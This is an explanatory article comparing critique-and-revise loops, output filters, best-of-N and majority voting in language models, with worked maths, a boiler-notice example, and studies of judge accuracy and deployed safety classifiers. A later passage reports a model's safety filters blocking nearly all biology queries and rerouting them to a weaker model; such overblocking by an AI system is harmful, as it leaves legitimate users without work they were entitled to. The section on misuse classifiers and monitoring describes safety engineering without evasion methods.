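# Critique-and-revise loops in language models, compared with filtering outputs

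## What a critique-and-revise loop is, and what a filter is

In a critique-and-revise loop, a language model drafts a complete answer, a critic describes what is wrong with the draft, and the model uses that critique to write a new version. The critic may be the same model, and the cycle can run once or many times. An output filter is simpler. It checks a finished draft and either passes or blocks it, without changing it. Developers use both methods to keep bad answers from reaching users. Both use computing power that could instead go toward asking the model the same question several times and keeping the best reply.

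All three exist because a language model does not give one fixed answer to a question. Given some text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, a token being a word or a piece of one. To write, it draws a token at random according to those probabilities, appends it and repeats. A prompt $x$ therefore fixes only a probability distribution over whole answers,

$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_i p(w_i \mid w_1, \dots, w_{i-1}, x),$$

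where the $w_i$ are the tokens of the answer $y$. Each draft is one draw from this distribution, written $y \sim p(\cdot \mid x)$. The variation is easy to see in practice: across hundreds of runs of OpenAI's model GPT-4o, as Abdali, Solodko and colleagues found in *Self-reflecting Large Language Models* (2025), identical prompts and settings could still produce different responses.

Nobody can write down in general what makes a draft good to a user. *From Decoding to Meta-Generation* (Welleck, Bertsch and colleagues, 2024), a survey of methods that spend extra computation while a model is answering, assumes that each user has some underlying measure of acceptability and that practical methods aim to satisfy a stand-in for it. The stand-in may be a test suite, a scoring model trained on human ratings, or a language model instructed to judge. Loops and filters both need such a judge, but they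 use its judgments differently.

### Using a judgment to choose

An output filter is a function $F(x, y)$ that equals 1 if the draft passes and 0 if it does not. The user receives

$$\text{output} = \begin{cases} y & \text{if } F(x, y) = 1 \\ m & \text{if } F(x, y) = 0, \end{cases}$$

where $m$ is a stock message or nothing at all. Microsoft builds filtering into its Azure OpenAI Service, where a group of classifiers (programs that sort text into categories) reads both the user's prompt and the model's completion and acts on certain kinds of harmful content. Only the check on the completion is an output filter in the sense used here, since the check on the prompt happens without any draft to look at.

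A refusal is a reply $r$ that declines the request instead of answering it. A filter can send one as its stock message, but very often the model writes the refusal itself, because training has made $r$ the likely draw from $p(\cdot \mid x)$ for certain prompts. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) write in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* that the models behind ChatGPT were traditionally trained either to comply fully or to refuse outright, depending on the user's intent. A blocked draft and a refusal look much alike to the user, but a filter withholds an answer the model has already written, whereas a model that refuses may never have written one.

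Best-of-N needs more than one draft. The model writes $N$ of them independently, $y^{(1)}, \dots, y^{(N)}$, a judge gives each a score $v$, and the user receives the highest scorer:

$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_{n \le N} \; v(x, y^{(n)}).$$

Filtering and best-of-N overlap. If the model generates a new draft whenever the filter blocks one, the process is a kind of repeated sampling called rejection sampling. In an example from Welleck and colleagues, a text is sampled, discarded if it is not valid JSON (a strict data format), and sampled again.

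Majority vote, also called self-consistency, needs no judge of quality. It extracts the final answer $a(y)$ from each of $N$ independent drafts and returns the most common one:

$$\hat{a} = \arg\max_{a} \sum_{n=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}\left[a(y^{(n)}) = a\right],$$

where $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. This works when drafts end in something countable, such as a number. It also takes at least three drafts to be of much use. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?*, tested voting over two answers with ties going to the earlier one, and pointed out that two-way voting of this kind cannot improve on the first answer so long as both answers are readable.

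The research literature groups best-of-N and majority vote as parallel methods. *Towards Better Exploration in Sequential Test-Time Scaling* (2026) gives the usual description, in which the model samples $N$ independent answers and the method then tries to select the best. Because the answers are independent, no draft benefits from what the judge noticed about another, and the user receives text that the model wrote from $x$ alone.

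### Using a judgment to write

A loop starts with an ordinary draft and then alternates between two further steps:

$$y_0 \sim p(\cdot \mid x), \qquad c_t \sim C(\cdot \mid x, y_t), \qquad y_{t+1} \sim R(\cdot \mid x, y_t, c_t).$$

Here $C$ is the critic, $c_t$ is its critique of draft $y_t$, and $R$ is the reviser, which writes the next draft, $y_{t+1}$. After each critique, a stopping rule decides whether to continue or return $y_t$. Madaan, Tandon and colleagues published this algorithm, in different notation, in *Self-Refine* (2023). They use one model to write the first draft, the critiques and the revisions, and change only the prompt. Their full version also shows the reviser every earlier draft and critique so that it can avoid repeating mistakes. The algorithm returns the last draft, even if an earlier one was better.

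A critique gives more information than a low mark. Madaan and colleagues want it to be specific, meaning it points to concrete phrases in the draft, and actionable, meaning it proposes a concrete change. In one of their examples, a short program adds up the numbers from 1 to $n$ one at a time. The critique identifies the loop as the slow part and recommends the formula $n(n+1)/2$, which the revised program uses.

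The stopping rule can be as simple as a fixed number of rounds, or it can depend on the critique. In the revision procedure that Yang and colleagues tested, the model first criticises its answer without writing a new one. If the verdict is PASS, the procedure returns the first answer unchanged. Otherwise, the model revises it.

A few sentences of criticism can carry much more information than a verdict. A pass-or-block decision carries at most one bit, and a choice of one draft out of four carries at most two. Welleck and colleagues illustrate the difference with a compiler, the program that translates source code into something a computer can run. A compiler can report that the code fails, where it fails and what kind of error is responsible. Best-of-N can use these details only to prefer one program over another, whereas a reviser can use them to try to fix the code.

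A critique has room for new information but may not contain any. If a model critiques its own draft with nothing new to go on, the critique may be long, fluent and wrong. Welleck and colleagues therefore separate extrinsic refinement, where something from outside the model enters the loop, from intrinsic refinement, where nothing does. The outside source can be a person, a test result or a different model. Tayal, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning*, similarly sort these methods by whether the criticism comes from the model itself, external tools, other models, records of past attempts or a search over several lines of reasoning.

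### A notice about a boiler

Suppose a building manager asks a model for a notice to tenants about a boiler shutdown. The notice must

1. give the date and hours,
2. say that both heating and hot water will stop,
3. give a phone number for urgent problems,
4. say that the caretaker's office lends electric heaters, and
5. stay under 80 words.

The first draft reads:

> The boiler will be off for repairs on 14 January from 9 am to 3 pm. There will be no heating during this time. For urgent problems, call 555 0142.

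It meets requirements 1, 3 and 5. It leaves out the hot water and the heaters.

A filter can block this draft or pass it, but it doesn't improve the text. If it checks all five requirements, it blocks the draft, and the manager has no notice. If it checks only for offensive language, it passes the draft, and some tenants find out about the hot water only when they shower.

Best-of-N, with $N = 4$, produces three more notices. Suppose one mentions hot water and the phone number but omits the heaters, another mentions the heaters but omits the phone number, and the last is worse than the first draft. The judge picks one of the two that meet four of the five requirements. Together these two contain everything the manager asked for, but best-of-N cannot combine sentences from both, so it needs a single draft that meets all five. If one draft in twenty does, four draws will include such a draft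 about 19 per cent of the time. Majority vote cannot choose between the four notices because each is worded differently.

One round of critique and revision starts from the same flawed draft. The critique reads: "The second sentence mentions heating only; add hot water. The notice omits the heaters; add that the caretaker's office lends them." The revision reads:

> The boiler will be off for repairs on 14 January from 9 am to 3 pm, so there will be no heating or hot water. You can borrow an electric heater from the caretaker's office. The number for urgent problems is 555 0142.

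The draft now meets all five requirements, and the parts that were already right are still there. But the critic could have missed the hot water, or the reviser could have dropped the phone number while adding the heaters. A filter can block good drafts or pass bad ones, but it cannot damage a draft that it passes.

The example also makes the loop look a little too good, because the requirements are an explicit list and it is easy to check a notice against a list. Finding the fault in a proof or a medical answer may be as hard as producing a correct one.

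### Mixed and awkward cases

Real systems often use judgments both to revise drafts and to choose between them. A PASS verdict is in effect a filter inside a loop. Abdali and colleagues have a panel of models vote on each new version, and the process stops and keeps the previous version as soon as a majority finds the new one invalid or lacking in anything new. Some parallel methods are also hybrids. They draw several independent drafts and then ask a model to merge them into a final answer, which would have turned the two nearly complete boiler notices into a complete one. A method is revising if a draft, or a judgment about it, feeds into the writing of the next text, and choosing if the judgment only determines which existing text the user sees.

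Choosing among attempts also requires that the failed ones can be discarded. Yang and colleagues note that they can't simply be discarded when a model acts in a live system, because an action inside an app changes the app. For such tasks, their parallel procedures write two or four plans, select one and execute only that one. In their revision procedure, the model reviews its work after every two turns, adds its own advice to the record and continues from the current state.

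### What "dialectical" means

Some researchers call these loops dialectical. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hegel's Dialectics* (2016) describes dialectics as a method of argument that proceeds through contradiction between opposing sides. In Plato's dialogues, someone proposes a definition, Socrates objects, and the first speaker offers a more careful one. For G. W. F. Hegel, the nineteenth-century German philosopher, the opposing sides are ideas. A concept that looks stable proves one-sided, becomes its opposite, and is replaced by a new concept that includes both. Applied to a language model, the word means only a claim, an objection to it, and a new version that answers the objection.

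"Thesis, antithesis, synthesis", the formula many people know this pattern by and credit to Hegel, is a popular simplification. *Thought Flow Nets* (Schuff, Adel and Vu, 2021) attributes its spread to a later philosopher, Heinrich Moritz Chalybäus, and adds that the formula can suggest a single pass, while Hegel's process may go through several. The formula also fits much of Hegel's work badly. One section of his logic has two parts instead of three, and W. T. Stace, a commentator who otherwise defended the three-part reading, complained of "triads" with four terms.

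One of Hegel's actual arguments is more relevant here than the formula. Hegel objected to reasoning in which a contradiction only leads the thinker to discard a claim. The thinker then has nothing to work with until a new claim turns up, and may have to discard that one too. This closely resembles a filter with redrawing. Hegel argued instead that a claim fails for a particular reason, so its failure has content that the next claim can build on. His verb for this, *aufheben*, means both to cancel and to preserve, and the second boiler notice does both to the first.

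The analogy with Hegel has limits. He thought that each step followed necessarily, but Abdali and colleagues, who built their method on his scheme, concede that its steps do not, because the model can choose the angle of its objection. Designers also disagree about whether the critic has to object. Candussio's pipeline in *A Dialectic Pipeline for Improving LLM Robustness* (2026) allows the second step to agree with the first, whereas *Evaluating LLM Reasoning Beyond Correctness and CoT* (2025) includes a prompt that requires the critic to challenge even an answer it judges correct.

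In 2021, Schuff and colleagues built a self-correction system in which a small added network estimated how correct the current answer was. The system then shifted the scores of the possible answers in whatever direction raised that estimate, without producing a written critique. Constitutional AI, a training method that Anthropic published in 2022, has a model criticize its own replies in writing, using a set of written principles, and then rewrite them. Self-Refine followed in 2023 and, according to Tayal and colleagues, built on that work. It made the loop a general method that needs one model, three prompts and no further training.

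## What filtering can and cannot achieve

A filter changes how often each draft reaches the user, and that is all it changes. With rejection sampling, where the model redraws until a draft passes, the user receives drafts from the distribution

$$p_F(y \mid x) = \frac{p(y \mid x)\,F(x,y)}{\sum_{y'} p(y' \mid x)\,F(x,y')}.$$

Filtering sets the probability of each blocked draft to zero and multiplies the probabilities of the drafts that pass by the same factor, so that they still sum to one. If the model would never write a draft, then $p(y \mid x) = 0$, and that probability stays at zero however good the filter is.

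Rare drafts are possible but expensive. Let $p$ be the probability that a draft is acceptable, and let the filter be perfect. The first acceptable draft is number $k$ with probability $(1-p)^{k-1}p$, so the average number of drafts is

$$\sum_{k=1}^{\infty} k\,(1-p)^{k-1}p = \frac{1}{p}.$$

If one boiler notice in twenty meets all five requirements, a perfect filter needs twenty drafts on average to find one that does. Twenty drafts include a complete notice only 64 per cent of the time, and raising that chance to 95 per cent takes 59 drafts. The number of drafts needed rises quickly as requirements are added. If a model meets each requirement 80 per cent of the time, independently of the others, ten requirements take about nine drafts on average and twenty take about 87.

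The value of $p$ also varies between questions, which is not visible in an average. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, analysed stored answers from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, to 128 competition mathematics problems. On average, the model was right 27 per cent of the time. If every problem were equally hard, ten drafts would include a right answer 96 per cent of the time. The measured rates for each problem give a figure of only 61 per cent, because the model almost never solved 44 of the 128. With thousands of drafts per problem, the model produced at least one right answer to 98 per cent of the problems, but $1/p$ was very large for many of them.

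A second model can contribute drafts that the first would never write, but models tend to fail on the same problems. Iyengar calculated that adding drafts from Google's Gemma-7B would gain 5 percentage points if the two models failed independently, but the actual gain was 1.6 points.

### How far best-of-N moves the output

Best-of-N has a similar limit. It can return a draft $y$ only if $y$ is among the $N$ samples, which happens with probability at most $N\,p(y \mid x)$. Best-of-four can therefore make any particular draft at most four times as likely as it is with a single sample.

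To measure the change across all drafts at once, researchers use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If $q$ is the new distribution and $p$ the old one, it is

$$D(q \,\|\, p) = \sum_y q(y \mid x) \log \frac{q(y \mid x)}{p(y \mid x)},$$

which is zero when the two are identical and grows as $q$ favours drafts that were rare under $p$. For best-of-N,

$$D \le \log N - \frac{N-1}{N}.$$

The formula comes from looking only at ranks. Give each draft a number $u$ between 0 and 1, the fraction of the model's drafts that score no higher. For an ordinary draft $u$ is uniform, and the largest of $N$ independent uniform numbers has density $N u^{N-1}$. If ties are rare enough to ignore, the divergence is

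$$\int_0^1 N u^{N-1} \log\left(N u^{N-1}\right) du = \log N - \frac{N-1}{N}.$$

With natural logarithms, this comes to 0.64 at $N = 4$, 3.6 at $N = 100$ and 5.9 at $N = 1000$. Going from 100 drafts to 1000 takes ten times as much compute and adds only 2.3.

The formula is only an upper bound, though researchers long quoted it as an exact value. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proved this and gave an example where the formula is far above the true divergence. In the example, a model outputs 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the judge prefers 1. More draws make a 1 almost certain, but the true divergence never exceeds $\log 2$, about 0.69, while the formula grows without limit. The formula is close to exact when the same draft is unlikely to appear twice among the $N$, as is usually the case with long texts. *Information Theoretic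 Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) derived matching bounds for other measures of divergence.

Developers usually welcome a small divergence because it implies that the model keeps most of its other abilities. Best-of-$N$ also achieves a large gain in preference relative to its divergence. Beirami and colleagues show that its answer can beat a fresh draft at most $N/(N+1)$ of the time, and nearly that often when ties are rare, because the fresh draft and the $N$ original drafts are all equally likely to score highest. Best-of-four thus wins up to 80 per cent of such comparisons.

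Whether filtering improves the outputs depends on the judge that chooses them. The divergence measures only how far filtering shifts the outputs, and a judge that selects confident wrong answers shifts them just as far as a good one does.

### A judge that makes mistakes

Suppose drafts are right 30 per cent of the time, and the judge accepts 90 per cent of right drafts and 20 per cent of wrong ones. Out of 1,000 drafts, the judge accepts 270 of the 300 right ones and 140 of the 700 wrong ones, so $270/410$ of the accepted drafts, or about 66 per cent, are right. Drawing 10,000 drafts gives ten times as many accepted drafts, but the same share of them are right.

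On a harder question, where drafts are right 1 per cent of the time, the same judge accepts 9 right drafts and 198 wrong ones out of 1,000, so only about 4 per cent of accepted drafts are right. This low accuracy is easy to miss because the judge accepts a draft after about five attempts on average, while a perfect filter would need a hundred.

Iyengar gives an exact formula for this. Write $\tau$ for the share of right drafts that the judge accepts and $f$ for the share of wrong ones. A draft is both right and accepted with probability $a = \tau p$, and accepted at all with probability $s = \tau p + f(1-p)$. If the system draws $N$ drafts and returns one of the accepted ones at random, or nothing if there are none, the user gets a right answer with probability

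$$S_N = \frac{a}{s}\left(1 - (1-s)^N\right).$$

The term in brackets is the chance that the judge accepts at least one draft, and it approaches 1 as $N$ grows. The fraction $a/s$ does not depend on $N$, so it is the ceiling on $S_N$. In the first example, $S_N$ is 27 per cent for one draft, 58 per cent for four and just under 66 per cent for ten.

The model answers correctly 27 per cent of the time with the filter and 30 per cent without it, because a filter given only one draft can withhold a right answer but cannot produce one. The filter also reduces wrong answers from 70 to 14 per cent, so whether the trade is a good one depends on how much worse a wrong answer is than none. Iyengar found the same loss of right answers in an AI agent that fixes faults in real software. With one attempt per fault, a filter lowered the share of faults fixed from 32.5 to 25.1 per cent.

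The two kinds of mistake have different effects once there are many drafts. Rejecting right drafts mostly wastes computing power, since another may come along, whereas accepting wrong ones sets the ceiling. Odds make this easier to see:

$$\frac{\text{right among accepted}}{\text{wrong among accepted}} = \frac{p}{1-p} \times \frac{\tau}{f}.$$

The judge in the example multiplies the odds that a draft is correct by $0.9/0.2 = 4.5$, whatever the starting odds. To reach 66 per cent on the harder question, the judge would have to accept fewer than one in 200 wrong drafts.

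### What happens with real tests

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) measured this ceiling for computer programs in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*. Models of varying strength wrote many solutions to the short Python tasks in the HumanEval and MBPP benchmarks. The benchmarks' original tests decided which programs to accept, and a much larger set of hidden tests determined which accepted programs were correct. One task asked for the positive numbers in a list. A program that also rounded every number down to an integer passed the original tests because they contained only integers.

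Among the programs that passed the tests, those from weaker models were more often wrong. For some weaker models, this happened so often that even with unlimited attempts they would be right less often than GPT-4o was on a single attempt. A cheap model with a test suite therefore cannot be relied on to replace a more expensive model.

Stroebl and colleagues then penalized wrong answers. A correct program earned 1 point, a wrong one that passed lost a fixed number of points, and returning nothing scored 0. When a wrong program lost 4 points, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models shown, even though extra attempts carried no penalty of their own. With a high enough penalty for wrong programs, the best limit was zero attempts.

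More attempts can make results worse, even though each draft is independent of the last, because tasks differ in difficulty. Stroebl and colleagues illustrate this with two kinds of task, using values they observed for the model Llama 3.1 8B. A draft is right 87 per cent of the time on easy tasks, which make up 58 per cent of the total, and 13 per cent of the time on hard ones. The tests accept every right program and a quarter of wrong ones. Under these assumptions, a program accepted on the first attempt is right about 84 per cent of the time. But a rejection is evidence that the task is hard, and raises the probability of that from 42 to 83 per cent. A program accepted on the second attempt is therefore right only about 58 per cent of the time. By the third attempt the figure is about 42 per cent, and from then on attempts add more wrong programs than right ones to those accepted.

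These results come from short programming tasks and human-written tests, and the decline was much more gradual for some models than for others. But the ceiling follows from arithmetic, so it applies to any judge that sometimes accepts wrong answers.

Iyengar later tested whether more verdicts could raise the ceiling, using stored verdicts from eight language models to compare one verdict with a majority of nine, each from a randomly picked judge. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the majority raised the share of right answers by 1.2 percentage points with four drafts and 4.8 with 64. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, it made almost no difference. A third of the wrong answers there were accepted by at least six of the eight judges, so extra verdicts mostly repeated the mistake. Extra verdicts lower the ceiling whenever they multiply the acceptance rate for wrong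 answers by a larger factor than the rate for right answers.

A judge that scores answers can do better than one that only accepts or rejects them, because best-of-N depends only on the judge's accuracy at the top of the scale. Iyengar found that picking the answer with the highest score from one combination of judges gave 86 to 93 per cent on MATH-500, against about 81 per cent for accept-or-reject judging. On GPQA, the same scores gave about 43 per cent, which was worse than a single accept-or-reject verdict.

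A model can filter its own outputs without a separate judge, but a weak model judges poorly. Mirzaei (2026), in *Sample More, Reflect Less*, had small models write eight answers to each mathematics question and then pick the best. For a model with 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), a majority vote over the same eight answers scored 8.0 and 11.3 points higher than the model's own picks on two benchmarks. At 7 billion parameters, the gaps were 2.0 and 1.3 points, too small to distinguish from chance. Mirzaei separately compared revision with further sampling.

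Iyengar finds that the share of wrong programs that pass HumanEval's original tests rises with the strength of the model, from 1.5 per cent for the weak Vicuna-7B to 31 per cent for GPT-4o. This seems to contradict Stroebl and colleagues, but both results hold because a strong model writes few wrong programs and its mistakes are harder to catch. Suppose one model is right 90 per cent of the time and 31 per cent of its wrong programs pass. About 3 per cent of its accepted programs are then wrong. If another model is right 10 per cent of the time and 1.5 per cent of its wrong programs pass, the figure is about 12 per cent. A developer who changes the model therefore has to measure the judge's accuracy again.

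### What a deployed safety filter costs

Filters still have practical advantages besides leaving approved drafts unchanged. Developers can run the filter as a separate program, replace it without retraining the main model, and measure its false-positive and false-negative rates on labelled examples.

Anthropic's constitutional classifiers block help with weapons such as chemical and biological ones. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) starts from a written list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. A language model generates examples of each, which are used to train one classifier to check prompts and another to check answers. The second classifier reassesses the answer at each token, so it can stop an answer partway through. Anyone with access to the list can read what the filter is supposed to block and can change it, although the list does not explain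 why the trained classifier made a particular decision. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a filter with openly published weights, also labels its training examples by rule, so its developers can trace a failure to the part of the policy that needs more data.

Sharma and colleagues found that the classifiers raised refusals on real traffic to Anthropic's chatbot by 0.38 percentage points, or about one extra refusal per 260 queries. The classifiers also increased the compute needed to run the model by 23.7 per cent.

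The successor is much cheaper. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, begin with a probe, a very small classifier that reads the numbers the main model has already computed while writing. It sends about 5.5 per cent of traffic to a larger classifier, and a weighted average of the two scores decides. Since the first stage only refers suspicious exchanges onward, its mistakes cost a little computing power instead of a refusal. The researchers compared four designs:

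| Design | Added compute (previous generation = 100) | Live queries refused |
|---|---|---|
| Previous generation: separate checks on prompt and answer | 100 | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads prompt and answer together | 150 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one if needed | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier combined | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The last row comes from a month of live traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, ending on 1 January 2026, in a shadow deployment, where a filter scores queries without acting on them. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the filter added roughly 1 per cent to compute, and describes its refusal rate of 0.05 per cent as an 87 per cent drop from the original system's 0.38 per cent. That comparison is generous, because the researchers' own version of the older system refused only 0.073 per cent, which makes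 the drop closer to a third. The 0.05 per cent counts every query the filter flagged, including any that were really harmful, so the rate of wrongly flagged queries can be no higher.

When harmful queries are rare, most of the queries a filter blocks can be harmless, even if it blocks only a tiny share of all harmless queries. If one query in 10,000 is harmful, and a filter blocks 95 per cent of harmful queries and 0.05 per cent of harmless ones, about five out of six blocked queries will be harmless.

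The probe is less independent than the filter because it reads one model's internal state. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) goes further and has Claude assess each conversation after replying, which takes only a short instruction and a few tokens. These assessments caught 78 per cent of the conversations that a stronger classifier flagged, with a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent. That false-alarm rate is twenty times the share of all queries that the newer classifiers flag. Anthropic uses the assessments to monitor conversations, not to block them.

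One weakness of full separation is that a filter protects only the traffic that passes through it. According to *Anthropic Risk Report* (Constantin, 2026), Anthropic's bioweapon classifiers were off for 133 million exchanges with contractors.

Low refusal rates also depend on where the developer sets the threshold. For Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, Anthropic chose a much wider "safety margin" than before, so the filters deliberately block requests that are probably harmless in order to miss fewer harmful ones. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) acknowledges that this frustrates legitimate users. At launch the filters blocked almost all biology queries and passed them to a less capable model. In a statement quoted in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, Anthropic said that more than 95 per cent of sessions involved no such switch, but that average did not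 reflect biologists' experience. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reported that in independent tests that triggered the filters, Fable 5's accuracy on the hardest part of GPQA fell from 93.18 to 55.56 per cent.

Anthropic then rewrote the biology rules to describe harmless uses in more detail, and retrained the classifier on the new rules. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that this cut biology-related switches to the weaker model by about 85 per cent. Requests in virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to that model.

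## The critique step: finding what is wrong

A critique can improve a draft only if the critic notices something the writer missed. When both are the same model, it is puzzling that the model didn't write the better draft in the first place. The usual explanation is that recognising a good answer takes less ability than producing one.

### Why judging can be easier than writing

A Sudoku player has to search through many ways of filling the empty cells to solve a puzzle, but can check a filled grid just by looking for repeated numbers in each row, column and box. *Peer-Predictive Self-Training for Language Model Reasoning* (2026) describes logical reasoning in the same way. Writing a proof requires finding a chain of deductions from the premises to the conclusion, while checking it means testing whether each deduction holds.

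With a perfect checker, any problem that has a solution can be solved, though perhaps very slowly, by testing candidates until one passes. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) points out that the advantage of checking over solving is therefore that it avoids this search. The P versus NP question in computer science is whether the search can always be avoided, so that every problem with quickly checkable solutions can also be solved quickly. The search is harder still in creative work, since a good story has to be both well written and new. But the checker there is only approximate, so using it to choose among candidates raises the expected quality without guaranteeing a good result.

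Some questions involve hardly any search. A model asked for the capital of a country either recalls the name or doesn't. *The Future of Facts* (Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre, 2026) therefore separates three kinds of advantage that judging an answer can have over producing one. The computational kind covers puzzles and proofs. The aesthetic kind lets people recognise great prose that they cannot write. The factual kind resembles the difference between remembering a name and picking it from a list.

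In all three cases the judge has a finished answer to look at. Listing in advance everything an acceptable answer needs is a different task, which *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) classes as generation from scratch. A model that applies a checklist well may still leave things out when it has to write one.

### The generation-verification gap

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, turned this intuition into a quantity that researchers can measure. Let $u(x,y)$ be the true quality of answer $y$ to prompt $x$, and let $J(f)$ be the average quality of the answers that model $f$ writes. A verifier $g$, which may be the same model, gives each answer a score $\hat{u}_g(x,y)$. A function $w$ turns the score into a weight, and the weights change how often each answer appears:

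$$f_w(y \mid x) \propto f(y \mid x)\, w\big(\hat{u}_g(x,y)\big).$$

If $w$ is 1 for scores above a threshold and 0 for the rest, $f_w$ is the distribution that a filter with redrawing produces. The generation-verification gap is the resulting improvement in average quality:

$$\text{gap}(f,g) = J(f_w) - J(f).$$

For a single prompt, with averages taken over the answers that $f$ writes, this becomes

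$$\text{gap} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[w\,u]}{\mathbb{E}[w]} - \mathbb{E}[u] = \frac{\text{Cov}(w,u)}{\mathbb{E}[w]},$$

so the gap is positive exactly when the weights correlate positively with quality. A verifier that approves everything has a gap of zero.

The error-prone judge in the earlier filtering example raised the share of right drafts from 30 to about 66 per cent, a gap of 36 percentage points. Song and colleagues also define a relative gap, which divides the improvement on each prompt by the room left for improvement. Here the relative gap is 36 out of 70 points, or 51 per cent. It is useful for strong models, since a model already right 99 per cent of the time can gain only one point.

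The gap measures how well verdicts work for choosing between answers. A critic in a loop must also locate and describe the fault, which is harder. A positive gap is encouraging for a loop, but a model with one could still write useless critiques.

Song and colleagues had models from the Qwen, Llama and Yi families write 128 answers to each problem and judge every answer once. On two sets of mathematics problems, keeping only the answers a model approved raised accuracy for the medium-sized and large models when they reasoned in writing before giving a verdict. For the smallest models, it left accuracy unchanged or lowered it with nearly every judging method, even though some of their answers were right. The gains were often modest. For a 72-billion-parameter Qwen-2 model, each of three judging methods raised accuracy by 2.1 to 2.5 points, and keeping only the answers that passed all three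 raised it by 3.7.

With the more stable judging methods, the relative gap grew steadily with the computing power used to train the model. When Song and colleagues used different models as writer and verifier, a stronger verifier widened the gap and a stronger writer narrowed it. The narrowing fits Iyengar's finding that a strong model's mistakes are harder to catch.

The results were more surprising on 288 four-by-four Sudoku puzzles. The 72-billion-parameter model solved 8.8 per cent, and its own checks added 17 percentage points, almost tripling its accuracy. The 7-billion-parameter model solved 2.1 per cent and gained nothing. Checking a grid is easy in principle, but the model still has to do it correctly. Song and colleagues suspect that the training data contained plenty of marked mathematics but very little marked Sudoku.

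The gap almost vanished on Natural Questions, a collection of factual questions. None of the four Qwen-2 models gained as much as one point, including the largest, which answered 41 per cent correctly.

### Checking facts

Davidson and colleagues, by contrast, found that models learned to recognise facts before they could produce them. They trained eight open models on sentences stating 150 invented facts, such as the cure for a disease that does not exist, and all eight showed this pattern. When training continued on unrelated material, the models quickly lost the ability to produce these facts, while recognition declined more slowly and levelled off higher.

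Commercial models showed similar differences on real facts. GPT 5.4 was right half the time when asked for the scores of basketball games from around 2013. When shown a score, it accepted 80 per cent of correct ones and rejected 88 per cent of false ones. Neither recall nor checking was reliable for lottery numbers, which few people write about, but both were reliable for well-covered share prices. More reasoning effort made no meaningful difference to either ability.

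Davidson and colleagues suggest that Song and colleagues found no gap because their models had seen the facts often enough to produce correct answers about as well as they recognised them. That is hard to reconcile with a model that still missed 59 per cent of the questions. The source of the answers may matter more, since Davidson and colleagues supplied the answers to be judged, whereas Song and colleagues had models judge their own. A model already finds its own wrong answer plausible, so that answer is probably harder for it to reject than somebody else's. Davidson and colleagues did not test whether models could use their better recognition to choose among their own answers. The near-zero gap on Natural Questions is still the direct evidence on how well a model can check the facts in its own draft.

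Critics can also miss outdated facts. When Davidson and colleagues retrained models on a new answer to an old question, the models gave the new answer but accepted both as correct. A critic with this flaw would pass a draft containing the old answer. GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 showed a milder form of the problem with music charts, where they were more likely to accept a wrong song for a given rank and week if it had held that rank in a neighbouring week.

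### What each kind of critic can know

A model reviewing its own draft can read the whole text, an advantage it did not have while writing. The ending did not exist when the model wrote the beginning, so a contradiction between the two may be visible only afterwards. But as Tayal and colleagues note, self-critique cannot supply missing information when the mistake comes from a gap in the model's knowledge.

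Models are poor at catching their own mistakes, even when they have the necessary knowledge. *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) finds only a weak ability to do so in models that reason at length before answering. *AudioProcessBench* (2026) compared how well models judged their own reasoning about audio recordings with how well they judged other models' reasoning. Only two did better on their own reasoning. Four did worse, and Qwen3-Omni-30B-A3B and Step-Audio-R1 had two of the largest deficits. Even models that were good critics in general could be worse at judging their own reasoning.

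A different model used as the critic may have information that the writer lacks, and may not share its habits. The benefit depends on how different the two models are. Tayal and colleagues report that when several models with the same biases debate an answer, they tend to agree without adding anything. The critic can also be a copy of the same model in a fresh context, given the draft but not the reasoning behind it. Some systems for research mathematics set up their referees this way.

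Written principles give the critic information about what the reader wants. A model without a clinic's rules may write an accurate medical answer but leave out emergency symptoms, which the clinic requires every answer to mention. Given the rules, the same model can find the omission, but it cannot use them to check whether the medical claims are true.

Tests and tools can supply facts about the draft that rereading can't establish with certainty, such as what a program returns for a particular input. They work only where somebody has built a suitable test, and they find only the faults that the test covers. The model also has to interpret the result. Tayal and colleagues describe models that receive an accurate error message and then attribute the error to the wrong part of the code.

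Models often fail to correct their errors even when the feedback is accurate. In *CCTU* (2026), a benchmark in which models use software tools under strict rules, a program detects violations and explains them in detail. Claude Opus 4.6 corrected 65 per cent of its errors, the highest share of any model tested, and OpenAI's o3 corrected 19 per cent. Some models did worse when they reasoned for longer, apparently because the extra reasoning reinforced the original mistake.

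### RefineBench: with and without the answer sheet

People often ask a chatbot to improve an answer, but they don't always say what is wrong with it. In a collection of about 159,000 ChatGPT queries, roughly one in ten were requests for some kind of refinement. *RefineBench* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) introduces a benchmark that compares refinement with and without an explanation of what needs fixing.

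The benchmark has 1,000 problems from 11 fields. About a third are mathematics, and the rest include essay questions from Korean universities and questions from the California bar exam. Each problem has a checklist of about ten yes-or-no questions. Some checklists came from the institutions that set the problems. For most of the others, language models drafted a checklist from a reference answer, and the researchers edited it. Specialists with doctorates reviewed a sample of 854 checklist items and considered 96 per cent of them appropriate.

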